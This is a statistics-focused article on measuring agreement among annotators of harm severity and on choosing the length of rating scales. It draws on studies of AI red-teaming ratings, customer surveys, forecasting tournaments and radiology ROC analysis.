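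A safety team can avoid much of this dispute by reporting agreement for each level. For "severe", this is twice the number of items both raters called "severe", divided by the total number of "severe" ratings, or 20/40 = 50%. For "not severe", it is 1,940/1,960 = 99%. So when one rater calls an item "severe", the other agrees only half the time, which neither the 98% agreement nor the AC1 of 0.98 shows.

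Agreement on "severe" also doesn't change when someone adds easy items to the sample. Suppose the team drops 900 of the responses that both raters called not severe:

| Measure | All 1,000 responses | The remaining 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 98% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Agreement on "severe" | 50% | 50% |

Menzner and Leidner (2026) make a similar point in *Multi-Label Agreement* with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Annotators may disagree about which animal it shows, but they all agree that it isn't a horse, a cow or a goat, so a longer list of animals raises agreement. A harm taxonomy with many categories that rarely apply has the same effect.

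Averaging over categories adds another hidden choice, which is how much weight each category gets. If one harm category applies to 2% of items and another to 50%, then by Menzner and Leidner's formulas a pooled kappa-type coefficient gives the rare category about a thirteenth of the weight of the common one. A pooled AC1 gives the rare category almost twice the weight of the common one.

Kappa is the better single number for anyone who mainly cares about the rare level. When two raters use a rare level equally often, kappa is nearly the same as their agreement on it, which is why it was 0.49 here. However, AC1 varies less from sample to sample, according to simulations that Menzner and Leidner cite. They advise choosing the coefficient before seeing the results and reporting at least one alternative. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two models' labels for research papers, reports raw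 agreement, kappa and AC1 separately for each label.

Agreement on a rare level is estimated imprecisely because it depends on few items. If 10 of 20 ratings at that level are repeated, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. A team that wants a more precise estimate needs additional severe items, because adding harmless ones won't narrow the interval.

### Partial credit for near misses

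Kappa and AC1 treat every disagreement alike, so "low" against "medium" counts as much as "negligible" against "high". Weighted kappa gives partial credit according to the number of steps between the two ratings. With *k* levels and a gap of *i* steps, MedCalc's *Inter-rater agreement* calculator offers two sets of weights:

linear: w = 1 − i / (k − 1)

quadratic: w = 1 − i² / (k − 1)²

On a four-level scale, a one-step disagreement receives 0.67 of full credit with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic weights. The kappa formula stays the same, except that P_o and P_e now measure average credit instead of agreement.

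Here are 100 invented responses rated by two people on a four-level scale:

| | B: negligible | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: negligible | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A: low | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| A: medium | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| A: high | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The raters agree on 60 responses and are one step apart on the other 40. For these same ratings, kappa is 0.43 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights, and 0.80 with quadratic weights. But when one rater gives a response a "high", the other does so only half the time.

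Whether the extra credit is fair depends on what happens at each boundary. If a platform only computes a rough average, a one-step difference may hardly matter. If it blocks "high" and allows "medium", a one-step difference between those two levels determines whether content is blocked, yet a weight of 0.89 counts it as almost full agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

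α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits datasets in which each annotator sees only some of the items. The ordinal version calculates the distance between two levels by adding the number of ratings at all the levels between them to half the number at the two levels themselves, then squaring the sum. A step between levels with many ratings therefore counts for more than a step between levels with few. In the table, the step from negligible to low counts more than five times as much as the step from medium to high, and alpha is 0.78.

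AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. It uses the same credits as weighted kappa, and its chance term is

P_e = T × Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / [K(K − 1)]

where *T* is the sum of the weights in all K² cells of the table. With quadratic weights, AC2 is 0.86 for these ratings.

### One rater or a panel

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats ratings as numbers, which assumes equal steps between levels, and divides up their variance. One part, V_items, comes from real differences between items. Another, V_raters, comes from some raters being harsher than others throughout. The rest, V_rest, includes inconsistency and chance. For a single rater,

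absolute agreement = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_rest)

consistency = V_items / (V_items + V_rest)

The ICC for the mean of a panel of *k* raters is calculated by dividing V_raters and V_rest by *k*. If V_items is 1 and the other two are 0.5 each, a single rater has an ICC of 0.50 for absolute agreement and 0.67 for consistency. For the mean of five raters, these rise to 0.83 and 0.91. An "ICC = 0.91" reported without further detail could therefore come from annotators whose single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.50.

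*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language researchers, lists the usual ICC codes. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for one rater, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency for one rater. A *k* in place of the final 1 means the coefficient applies to the panel's average rating. ICC(1,1) is for items that each have a different random set of raters, which is common in crowdsourcing.

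The right version of the coefficient depends on how the ratings will be used. If one moderator's rating decides whether a post stays up, the panel figure is irrelevant. If a fixed cut point applies to everyone's ratings, differences in harshness matter, and a consistency coefficient overstates agreement because it ignores them. Consistency is enough if a single rater orders a queue, because being equally harsh on every item doesn't change the order. Ordinary correlation also ignores harshness. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI judge that scores everything 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores correlate with theirs at 0.95, but the kappa is only 0.45.

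Papers sometimes confuse these versions. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes ICC(3,1) as a measure of "absolute consistency" and gives its formula as

ICC(3,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

MS_R measures the variation between items, and MS_E measures the variation left after removing differences between items and between raters. The formula doesn't include constant differences in harshness between raters.

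The table below applies each coefficient to the 100 responses rated by A and B.

| Coefficient | What it shows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How often the raters choose the same level | 0.60 |
| Kappa | How far exact agreement exceeds that of unrelated raters with the same habits | 0.43 |
| AC1 | How far exact agreement exceeds an estimate of lucky guesses | 0.48 |
| Kappa, linear weights | The same as kappa, with credit falling steadily with each step | 0.63 |
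| Kappa, quadratic weights | The same as kappa, with little penalty for one step | 0.80 |
| Alpha, ordinal | How far disagreement falls below that of shuffled ratings | 0.78 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | The same as AC1, with little penalty for one step | 0.86 |
| ICC, one rater | How much of the variance in one rater's ratings reflects the items | 0.80 |
| ICC, mean of both raters | How much of the variance in their average reflects the items | 0.89 |

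### Merged levels and longer scales

A team can also raise a coefficient by merging levels after the raters have finished. Merging "negligible" with "low" and "medium" with "high" raises A and B's unweighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.76. The gain depends on which levels are merged. Separating "negligible" from the other three levels gives 0.58, and separating "high" from the other three gives 0.44.

Merging levels is legitimate if the decision doesn't distinguish between them. The 0.76 is therefore the relevant figure for a platform that treats medium and high alike, but it doesn't describe agreement on the four-level scale. If a platform acts only on "high", the 0.44 is more relevant.

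For the same reason, coefficients from scales of different lengths aren't comparable. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) studied this problem in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*. The effect can be large. Suppose two raters' impressions of severity follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8. If each rater splits the items into a milder and a more severe half, kappa is 0.59, with or without weights. If they use a very fine scale, unweighted kappa falls towards 0 because they almost never choose exactly the same number, while kappa with quadratic weights rises to about 0.8.

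Agreement on a five-level harm scale tends to look worse than agreement on a safe/unsafe label if a paper reports unweighted kappa, and better if it reports quadratic kappa, even if the annotators are the same people. To compare two scales, a researcher would have to convert the ratings from both to the same decision, such as block or allow, and compute agreement on that.

### Eight model releases, two coefficients

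The choice of coefficient changes the conclusion in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026). The study gave eight models that accept both text and images 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Annotators, 17 in the first phase and 12 in the second, gave 82,256 ratings on a five-level scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful". They also marked which of the harmless responses were plain refusals.

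| Model | Ratings at the lowest level | Refusals (included in the lowest level) | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 13% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 63% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | under 1% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Qwen Omni | 66% | 40% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 61% | 31% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Pixtral Large | 45% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
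| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Ratings of the two Claude models are the most reliable of the eight by AC2 but among the three least reliable by alpha. Ford and colleagues attribute this gap to the size of the disagreements. Most were a single step, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost none were extreme. They conclude that ordinal agreement was strong.

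That claim is true but limited, and the AC2 values are weak evidence for it. The eight models rank in the same order by AC2 as by the share of ratings at the lowest level, as one would expect from Vach and Gerke's objection. Even if all the ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were shuffled at random among its responses, AC2 with quadratic weights would still be about 0.88.

The low alphas may also be partly an artefact. *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of how well systems black out sensitive text, shows that alpha can fall sharply within a group of items whose labels are nearly uniform. Uniform labels can't fully explain the low alphas here, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same share of ratings at the lowest level but very different levels of disagreement. Disagreement was 6% of what shuffled ratings would produce for GPT-4o's responses and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

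*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier paper on the first four models, suggested that Claude's refusals had lowered its agreement. But in the later figures, the three models with the most refusals have the three highest alphas, probably because a plain refusal is easy to agree on. For the three models with low alphas, 46% to 57% of the ratings above the lowest level are "mildly harmful", compared with 14% to 21% for the other five models. Annotators seem to have had trouble deciding whether those responses were mildly harmful or not harmful.

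Alpha's ordinal distance would punish exactly this. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a disagreement between the lowest two levels would count about 60% as much as one between the lowest and the highest, because so many ratings sit at the lowest level. With quadratic weights it would count 6% as much. (The appendix names neither the distance that alpha used nor the weights in AC2.)

Which view is right depends on how the ratings are used. Confusing the lowest two levels does not matter for spotting extremely harmful responses. But it affects the study's main measure, the attack success rate, which counts any rating above the lowest level as a success. The rate is 19% for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude's rate depends heavily on the boundary between the lowest two levels, which annotators found hardest to place.

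Pooling the models hides how much agreement differs between them. Van Doren and Ford reported an alpha of about 0.80 for the first four models together, but the separate values range from 0.28 to 0.94. The pooled figure partly reflects how well raters tell a typical Pixtral response from a typical Claude one, which is easier than telling apart responses from the same model.

The exact-agreement figures in the appendix also need careful interpretation. The figure for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is 64%, but if 89% of ratings are at the lowest level, pairs of raters must agree at least 79% of the time. The 64% may therefore have been calculated by treating refusals as a separate level, or by counting agreement only when all the raters of a response agreed.

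### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers translate a coefficient into a word, usually from the scale in Landis and Koch (1977): up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. This scale is itself a form of binning, with cut points at round numbers. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

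These labels were meant for kappa but are now used for other coefficients too. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) applied them to AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study of interviews with 67 patients about personality disorders, and many others followed. Vach and Gerke argue that this should stop, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. The two raters with 10 severe responses in common have "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* calls an alpha of 0.81 and an ICC of 0.84 "almost perfect", though both coefficients have their own conventions. For alpha, 0.667 is a common minimum and 0.800 a common threshold for high agreement. An alpha of 0.65 would therefore be "substantial" by the kappa labels, even though it is below the common minimum for alpha.

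Even for kappa, a verbal label doesn't show whether the ratings are good enough. According to a University of York teaching page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how an assessment will be used. The two raters in the example have a kappa of 0.49, but both rate 2% of responses as severe, so a developer who only wants that share gets the same answer from either. But if a "severe" rating suspends a user's account, the disagreement is a serious problem, because half of the suspensions would not have happened with the other rater.

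A more informative standard for AI judges, used by Han and colleagues, is whether a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. This target is realistic, but people may not agree well enough for the decision either. A team can check this directly by counting how many decisions the disagreements would change. In the example, a platform that escalates a response when either rater calls it severe would escalate 30, and one that requires both would escalate 10. If missing a severe response is far worse than doing an unnecessary review, the 20 extra reviews are worthwhile, and the team can keep its raters even though their agreement is only "moderate".

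## How many levels people can use: experiments, simulations and forecasting records

With more levels on a scale, two raters have more ways to disagree, but each can also report more of what they noticed. Which effect is larger depends on how fine a distinction people can make reliably. The popular answer of about seven levels goes back to a 1924 paper by Symonds and gained support from George Miller's 1956 article on how many items the mind can tell apart at once. But Miller's evidence came from tasks such as judging the loudness of tones, and later researchers have doubted that it applies to other kinds of rating. Their own evidence comes from customer surveys, simulations, political forecasts and medical scans, not harm ratings.

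### Stores and restaurants

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a store or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions about the service on 11 scales. Ten scales had from 2 to 11 levels, and for the last one people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

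| Levels | Correlation between the two occasions | Correlation with an overall rating | Correlation of single answers with the combined answers from all scales | "Allowed you to express your feelings" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 73 |
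| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 79 |

Scales with two to four levels did worst on nearly every measure, and adding levels beyond about seven helped little. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 levels. They suggest fewer when people are in a hurry, because respondents found the shortest scales the quickest to use.

Most of the differences were small, though. None of the correlations with the overall rating differed significantly from any other, and only the scales with eight and nine levels were significantly more repeatable than the four-level scale. Those two were also significantly more repeatable than the 101-point scale, but people wrote down a number on that scale and circled one on the others, so the difference in format may partly explain the result.

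The comparison also somewhat favors long scales. People gave the overall rating on a scale from 0 to 100, and 7 of the 11 scales behind the combined answers had at least six levels. A two-level answer can't closely match such fine-grained measures, even if it answers a yes-or-no question well.

### One answer or thirty

The gap between short and long scales is widest for single answers, where the correlation is 0.87 with two levels and 0.97 with seven. The overall-rating column uses the sum of five answers per person, which reduces the effect of coarse scales because the rounding errors partly cancel.

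Suppose two questions about the same trait have a correlation of 0.5 when people answer on a continuous scale, and the answers follow a bell curve. If a researcher splits each set of answers at the median, the correlation falls to 0.33. The reliability of the total of *n* questions with an average correlation of *r* is

n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For a 30-question total, the split reduces reliability only from 0.97 to 0.94. For a single question it falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

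This affects how to interpret the simulations that recommend short scales. *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) simulated answers to 30 questions with correlations from 0.2 to 0.9. Reliability and validity rose with the number of levels, but hardly at all after seven, and the paper concluded that the best number was four to seven. *In Search of the Optimal Number of Response Categories in a Rating Scale* (Lee and Paek, 2014) simulated questionnaires of 5, 10 and 20 questions. It found virtually no difference between four, five and six levels, and the largest loss came from reducing three levels to two. The number of levels mattered slightly more for short questionnaires.

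A harm label usually comes from a single question, so these results probably understate how much a harm scale loses by having few levels.

Questionnaires are also usually meant to tell respondents apart, whereas harm ratings compare the things being rated. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses*, argue that ratings that compare things should use the distinctions people normally make, even if they could make finer ones. Shoppers may think of breakfast cereals only as high or low in calories. Given a five-point scale, they will spread their answers over it, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 may not affect what they buy. Viswanathan and Sudman first had people sort products into groups, then had people rate the same products. Raters used fewer points of the scale for qualities on which people had sorted the products into fewer groups.

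The argument partly supports short harm scales. A moderator who thinks only in terms of "leave it", "remove it" and "ask someone" might use a seven-level scale to record differences that mean nothing to them. But shoppers rate cereals for their own purposes, whereas harm ratings often go to platforms with different thresholds, and those platforms may need distinctions that the moderator doesn't.

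### What the simulations assume

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, studied agreement between raters, which is closer to the problem of harm annotation. They simulated pairs of raters who each judged 200 cases on scales of 2 to 100 levels, with 10,000 runs for each condition. Reliability, measured by a coefficient equivalent to kappa with quadratic weights, rose steeply up to seven levels and then hardly at all, and they concluded that seven levels are about as good as 100. In one condition, reliability was 0.54 with seven levels and 0.59 with 100.

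But they fixed how often the raters agreed exactly, at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70%, whatever the length of the scale. Agreeing on 60% of cases is easy with two levels and extraordinary with 100. Suppose raters use all *k* levels equally often, agree exactly 60% of the time, and otherwise pick two different levels at random. Kappa with quadratic weights is then

κ = 1 − 0.4 × k / (k − 1)

This gives 0.20 for two levels, 0.40 for three, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for 100, very close to the published figures. The leveling off after seven is therefore mostly a result of the arithmetic, because k / (k − 1) is already 1.17 at seven levels and can't fall below 1. Real raters with 100 levels would seldom agree exactly, but most of their disagreements would be small. The simulation can't be used to determine how many levels real raters can use.

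Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don’t Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, model the rater's uncertainty. Each simulated person has a true value drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The person forms an impression of that value, with some random error, and reports the level the impression falls into. The cut points between levels are evenly spaced from −2 to 2. If the size of the error doesn't depend on the scale, the ratings track the true values better as levels are added, up to somewhere between 5 and 10, after which more levels make no difference.

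The result changes if people's impressions become less accurate as scales get longer, an assumption Sun and colleagues consider more realistic. They tried three versions of it, and the best number of levels was seven, five or four, depending on how quickly the error grew. Using three questions instead of one improved the ratings but didn't change the best number of levels.

Their assumption is strong, because in all three versions the error is ten times as large with 20 levels as with 2. In the harshest version it grows from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations, so a person who could place items quite accurately on a two-level scale would have almost no idea where they belong on a 20-level one. Long scales probably do tire or confuse people somewhat, but someone who found 20 levels that confusing could just use four of them. The recommended numbers of levels depend on a growth rate that Sun and colleagues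 chose for the simulation rather than measured.

The experiments they cite had mixed results. In one from 2019, a personality questionnaire worked less well with sliders than with six levels. In another, from 2024, researchers randomly assigned people to report their moods six times a day for two weeks on either a seven-level scale or a slider. The slider ratings correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems. The 2024 study more closely resembles harm rating, since studies of this type usually ask a single question about each mood.

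In a simulation, Bandalos and Enders (1996), *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, found that ratings were more reliable when their distribution resembled that of the trait being rated. Adding levels also improved reliability, with most of the gain reached by five or seven levels. Harm doesn't follow a bell curve on most platforms, because nearly all content is harmless, so a number of levels that works well for rating moods or personality may not work well for harm.

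### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Forecasts of political events provide a more direct test, because they are probabilities that can later be checked against what happened. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In these data, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

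Forecasters could give any whole percentage. Friedman and colleagues replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the level it fell in and recalculated the Brier score. With two levels, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%. They chose the numbers of levels to match the language of intelligence reports, which may use seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain", three degrees of confidence, or only a phrase like "we assess", which implies that something is more likely than not.

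The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average across questions, with the median in brackets. "Superforecasters" are people who finished in the top 2% in any year.

| Forecasters | 7 equal levels | 3 equal levels | 2 equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
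| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The losses for all forecasters are two to three times the theoretical losses for evenly spread scores (1.0%, 5.6% and 12.5%). Many real forecasts were close to 0 or 100%, where rounding to a midpoint causes the largest losses.

The 562% is an average of the percentage changes Friedman and colleagues calculated for each question, so questions that superforecasters found easy have a huge influence on it. If someone gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% makes it 0.0625, which is 156 times as large but still small. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.093. It can't have risen by 562%, because that would make it 0.62, and a person who only ever says 25% or 75% can't score worse than 0.56, even by being wrong every time. The medians are a better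 guide to a typical question, and they still show a large loss.

The position of the cut points mattered here too. The 2015 US intelligence guidelines also have seven levels, but the lowest and highest are only about five percentage points wide. With these levels, the superforecasters' mean loss was 6.1% instead of 40.4%, and their median loss was 1.7% instead of 10.2%.

Friedman and colleagues report that their findings also held when they rounded each forecast to the average forecast in its level rather than to the level's midpoint.

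Another objection concerns the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It gives much more weight than the Brier score to thresholds near 0 and 1, and it penalizes confident mistakes severely. Friedman and colleagues repeated the seven-level analysis with this score. For forecasts between about 15% and 85%, rounding still made scores worse. For more extreme forecasts, rounding improved the median score of forecasters as a whole by 7.5%, because it moved overconfident people's forecasts away from 0 and 1, but it made the superforecasters' median score 55% worse.

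So the objection is right about ordinary forecasters at extreme probabilities, which is also where the most cautious platforms set their thresholds. That doesn't mean these platforms should use levels. If a classifier gives 1% when the true rate is 4%, recalibrating it fixes the error and, unlike rounding, keeps the order of the items.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal levels at which they could no longer detect a loss. For superforecasters it was 11.3 on average. Using a regression, they estimated that it was between three and four for an otherwise average forecaster outside that group, which is about as many levels as a typical harm scale has. Part of the difference is statistical, since a small loss is easier to detect in someone who answered many questions. But an hour of randomly assigned training in probabilistic reasoning raised the number by more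 than half a level, after adjusting for accuracy and the number of questions. Education and mathematical skill made no detectable difference.

Everyone in the tournament gave percentages, so the results can't show how people would have forecast on a shorter scale, such as one with seven phrases. The study is therefore more relevant to a vendor that computes a harm score and then bins it than to an annotator who chooses a level directly. Because the forecasts were probabilities, the study also provides little evidence about how finely people can judge severity.

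### Radiologists and the ROC curve

Radiologists' work is more like an annotator's, because they look at one case at a time and say how sure they are that something is wrong. Researchers often ask them for a rating from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal" and plot the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows, for each possible cutoff on the rating scale, the share of diseased cases a reader would catch and the share of healthy ones they would wrongly flag.

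*Chapter 11 Ratings Paradigm*, from an online textbook, builds a curve from the ratings of 60 healthy and 50 diseased cases in a clinical study.

| Rating | Healthy cases | Diseased cases | Healthy cases with this rating or higher | Diseased cases with this rating or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 22 | 2% | 44% |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 5% | 68% |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 18% | 78% |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 50% | 90% |
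| 1 | 30 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points on the curve. Five levels allow four useful cutoffs, so someone who could tolerate false alarms on 10% of healthy cases would have to choose between cutoffs that give 5% and 18%.

The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.86 if we join the points with straight lines, and 0.87 if we use the textbook's smooth curve through the same data. Merging the ratings into two levels leaves a single point. The straight-line area then falls to between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on which levels are merged, because many pairs of cases are now tied. A smooth curve can correct for the ties, but only by assuming a shape. If we assume that the reader's impressions of healthy and diseased cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the estimated area ranges from 0.82 to 0.93, again depending on the cut point. Having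 few levels therefore lowers the straight-line AUC and makes a rater's AUC hard to estimate precisely.

*Continuous versus categorical data for ROC analysis* (Wagner, Beiden and Metz, 2001) measured this loss of precision in simulations. Using five levels could make the estimate for a single reader much less precise, though the effect could be smaller in studies with several readers. But the simulated readers had continuous impressions, so coarse levels could only lose information. Gur and colleagues (2007) simulated readers whose underlying judgment was a plain yes or no, and found that a continuous scale added noise.

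Ratings from real readers can help show which assumption is closer to the truth. Rockette, Gur and Metz had five readers rate 95 cases for abdominal masses on both a 5-point and a 101-point scale. Rockette and Gur (2008), in *Selection of a Rating Scale in Receiver Operating Characteristic Studies*, later used these ratings to compare every diseased case with every healthy one, a total of 10,830 pairs across the five readers. On the 5-point scale, 1,222 pairs were tied. On the 101-point scale, the readers ranked 790 of those pairs correctly and 312 wrongly, and left 120 tied.

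Readers were right in 72% of the ties they broke with the finer ratings, so those ratings contained real information. But they were right in 92% of the pairs that the 5-point scale had already separated, so the extra distinctions were much less reliable than the coarse ones. If each tie counts as half right, the AUC over all these pairs rises only from 0.87 to 0.89.

In the same data, the five readers placed their cut points differently. A case that scored 40 out of 100 would be a 2 on one reader's five-point scale and a 3 for the other four. A case at 75 would be a 3 for one reader and a 4 for the rest. Two annotators could likewise have the same impression of a response but choose different levels. A numerical scale makes this difference easier to see and correct, but doesn't remove it, because one person's 40 may be another's 55.

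Other radiology studies found that the choice of scale hardly mattered. *Effects of the continuous and discrete confidence rating scales* (Hadjiiski, Chan and colleagues, 2005) compared four scales in a study of whether computer assistance improved readers' performance. An index based on part of the ROC curve ranged across the scales from 0.198 to 0.206 without the computer and from 0.365 to 0.369 with it, so every scale led to the same conclusion about the computer. *Binary and multi-category ratings* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' yes-or-no responses with near-continuous ratings. On average, the point from a reader's yes-or-no responses lay close to the ROC curve from their ratings, but that one point is enough only for users who want the same cutoff.

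Both coarse and fine scales have practical problems. Dawood, Todd-Pokropek and colleagues (1990), in *Optimal use of rating scales in ROC analysis*, report that readers with five levels often used mainly the two extremes, which left little data for the middle of the ROC curve. A continuous scale helped. But *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* warns that scores from 1 to 100 may not correspond to any decision a doctor makes in practice. Harm ratings from 0 to 100 could have the same problem if annotators have no rubric.

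### Better raters lose more

The forecasting results suggest that the right number of levels depends on who is rating. A simple model shows why. Suppose true severity follows a bell curve, and that a weak rater's impressions correlate with it at 0.5 and a strong rater's at 0.95. We then make the best possible estimate of true severity from each rating. The table shows how much the average squared error of that estimate rises when raters report a level instead of their full impression, assuming the best possible cut points.

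| Levels | Weak rater | Strong rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 336% |
| 4 | 4% | 109% |
| 7 | 1% | 41% |

Rounding adds little to the weak rater's error because that rater's own mistakes are already so large, but a four-level scale more than doubles the strong rater's error.

A longer harm scale is thus unlikely to help a team much if its annotators are hurried or have a vague rubric, and the money would be better spent on training or a clearer rubric. But the team should compare scale lengths again when its raters improve. If it settles on four levels because weak raters did no better with seven, the scale may later hide most of what better annotators or a better classifier could add.

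Using several annotators can also make up for a short scale. The average of five ratings on a four-level scale can take 16 different values, so it can separate items that a single annotator could not. This works only because annotators make different mistakes. If all five always chose the same level, the average could take only four values.

Many teams then reduce the panel's ratings to a single level, for example by majority vote. This increases the error more than it would for one annotator, because the panel's combined rating is more accurate than any one member's. If five weak raters make independent errors, the average of their impressions has a correlation of 0.79 with true severity. Rounding that average to one of four levels raises the error by 20%, compared with 4% for a single rater's impression.

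## How consistently human annotators rate severity

Ratings from two people like the weak rater in that model would correlate at 0.25, and ratings from two like the strong rater at 0.90. Agreement between real annotators of harm falls almost anywhere in this range, and sometimes below it. Agreement can be low because annotators differ in strictness, rank items differently, or rate the same item differently the second time. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another.

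### Shared order, different strictness

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested how language models harm people with disabilities. Four annotators, who had experience of disability or of probing AI systems for failures, rated 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They also rated each prompt mild, moderate or severe on three dimensions: time to respond, legal consequence and harm to the person. Alpha was 0.632 for harmfulness, 0.43 to 0.56 for the three severity dimensions, and 0.858 for the more factual question of which type of disability a prompt concerned. The harmfulness figure is slightly below the customary minimum for alpha, though the paper calls it "substantial".

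Much of the disagreement arose because some annotators rated more strictly than others. Their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the 12 categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Each annotator tended to give the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, but those differences must have been too small to change the ranking much. The 0.99 probably overstates how well they agreed on the order of individual prompts, because each category contains at least 10 prompts and errors on individual prompts partly cancel out.

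A shared order doesn't help much if a platform applies one cut point to everybody's ratings. Here are ten invented prompts rated by two annotators with medians of 4 and 2:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lenient annotator | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two annotators never rank any two prompts in opposite orders. But if the platform blocks everything rated 4 or above, it would block six prompts using the strict annotator's ratings and two using the lenient one's, so whether it blocks the other four depends on who rated them. If the platform has time to review only three prompts, it would choose A, B and C using either annotator's ratings.

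A team can correct for strictness by giving each annotator a separate cut point, here 5 for the strict one and 3 for the lenient one. The team needs to know how strict each annotator is, which is easy to tell when everyone rates the same items, as in *DisaBench*. When annotators rate different items, a high average could come from a strict annotator or an unusually harmful batch, unless the team assigned the items at random.

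The annotators also labeled three models' responses to these prompts, 525 in total, as "harmful" or "safe", with two people labeling each response. Kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. The two annotators disagreed on 143 responses, or 27%. The paper's counts imply that when one annotator chose "harmful", the other did so 48% of the time. Annotators can still differ in strictness when using a two-level label, because each has to decide where harm begins.

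Agreement was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which means ignoring a disability where it matters. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Since all the categories shared one set of guidelines, Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to real disputes among disabled people about what is harmful. That seems plausible, though shared guidelines can also be clearer about some categories than others.

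### Similar experts, very different results

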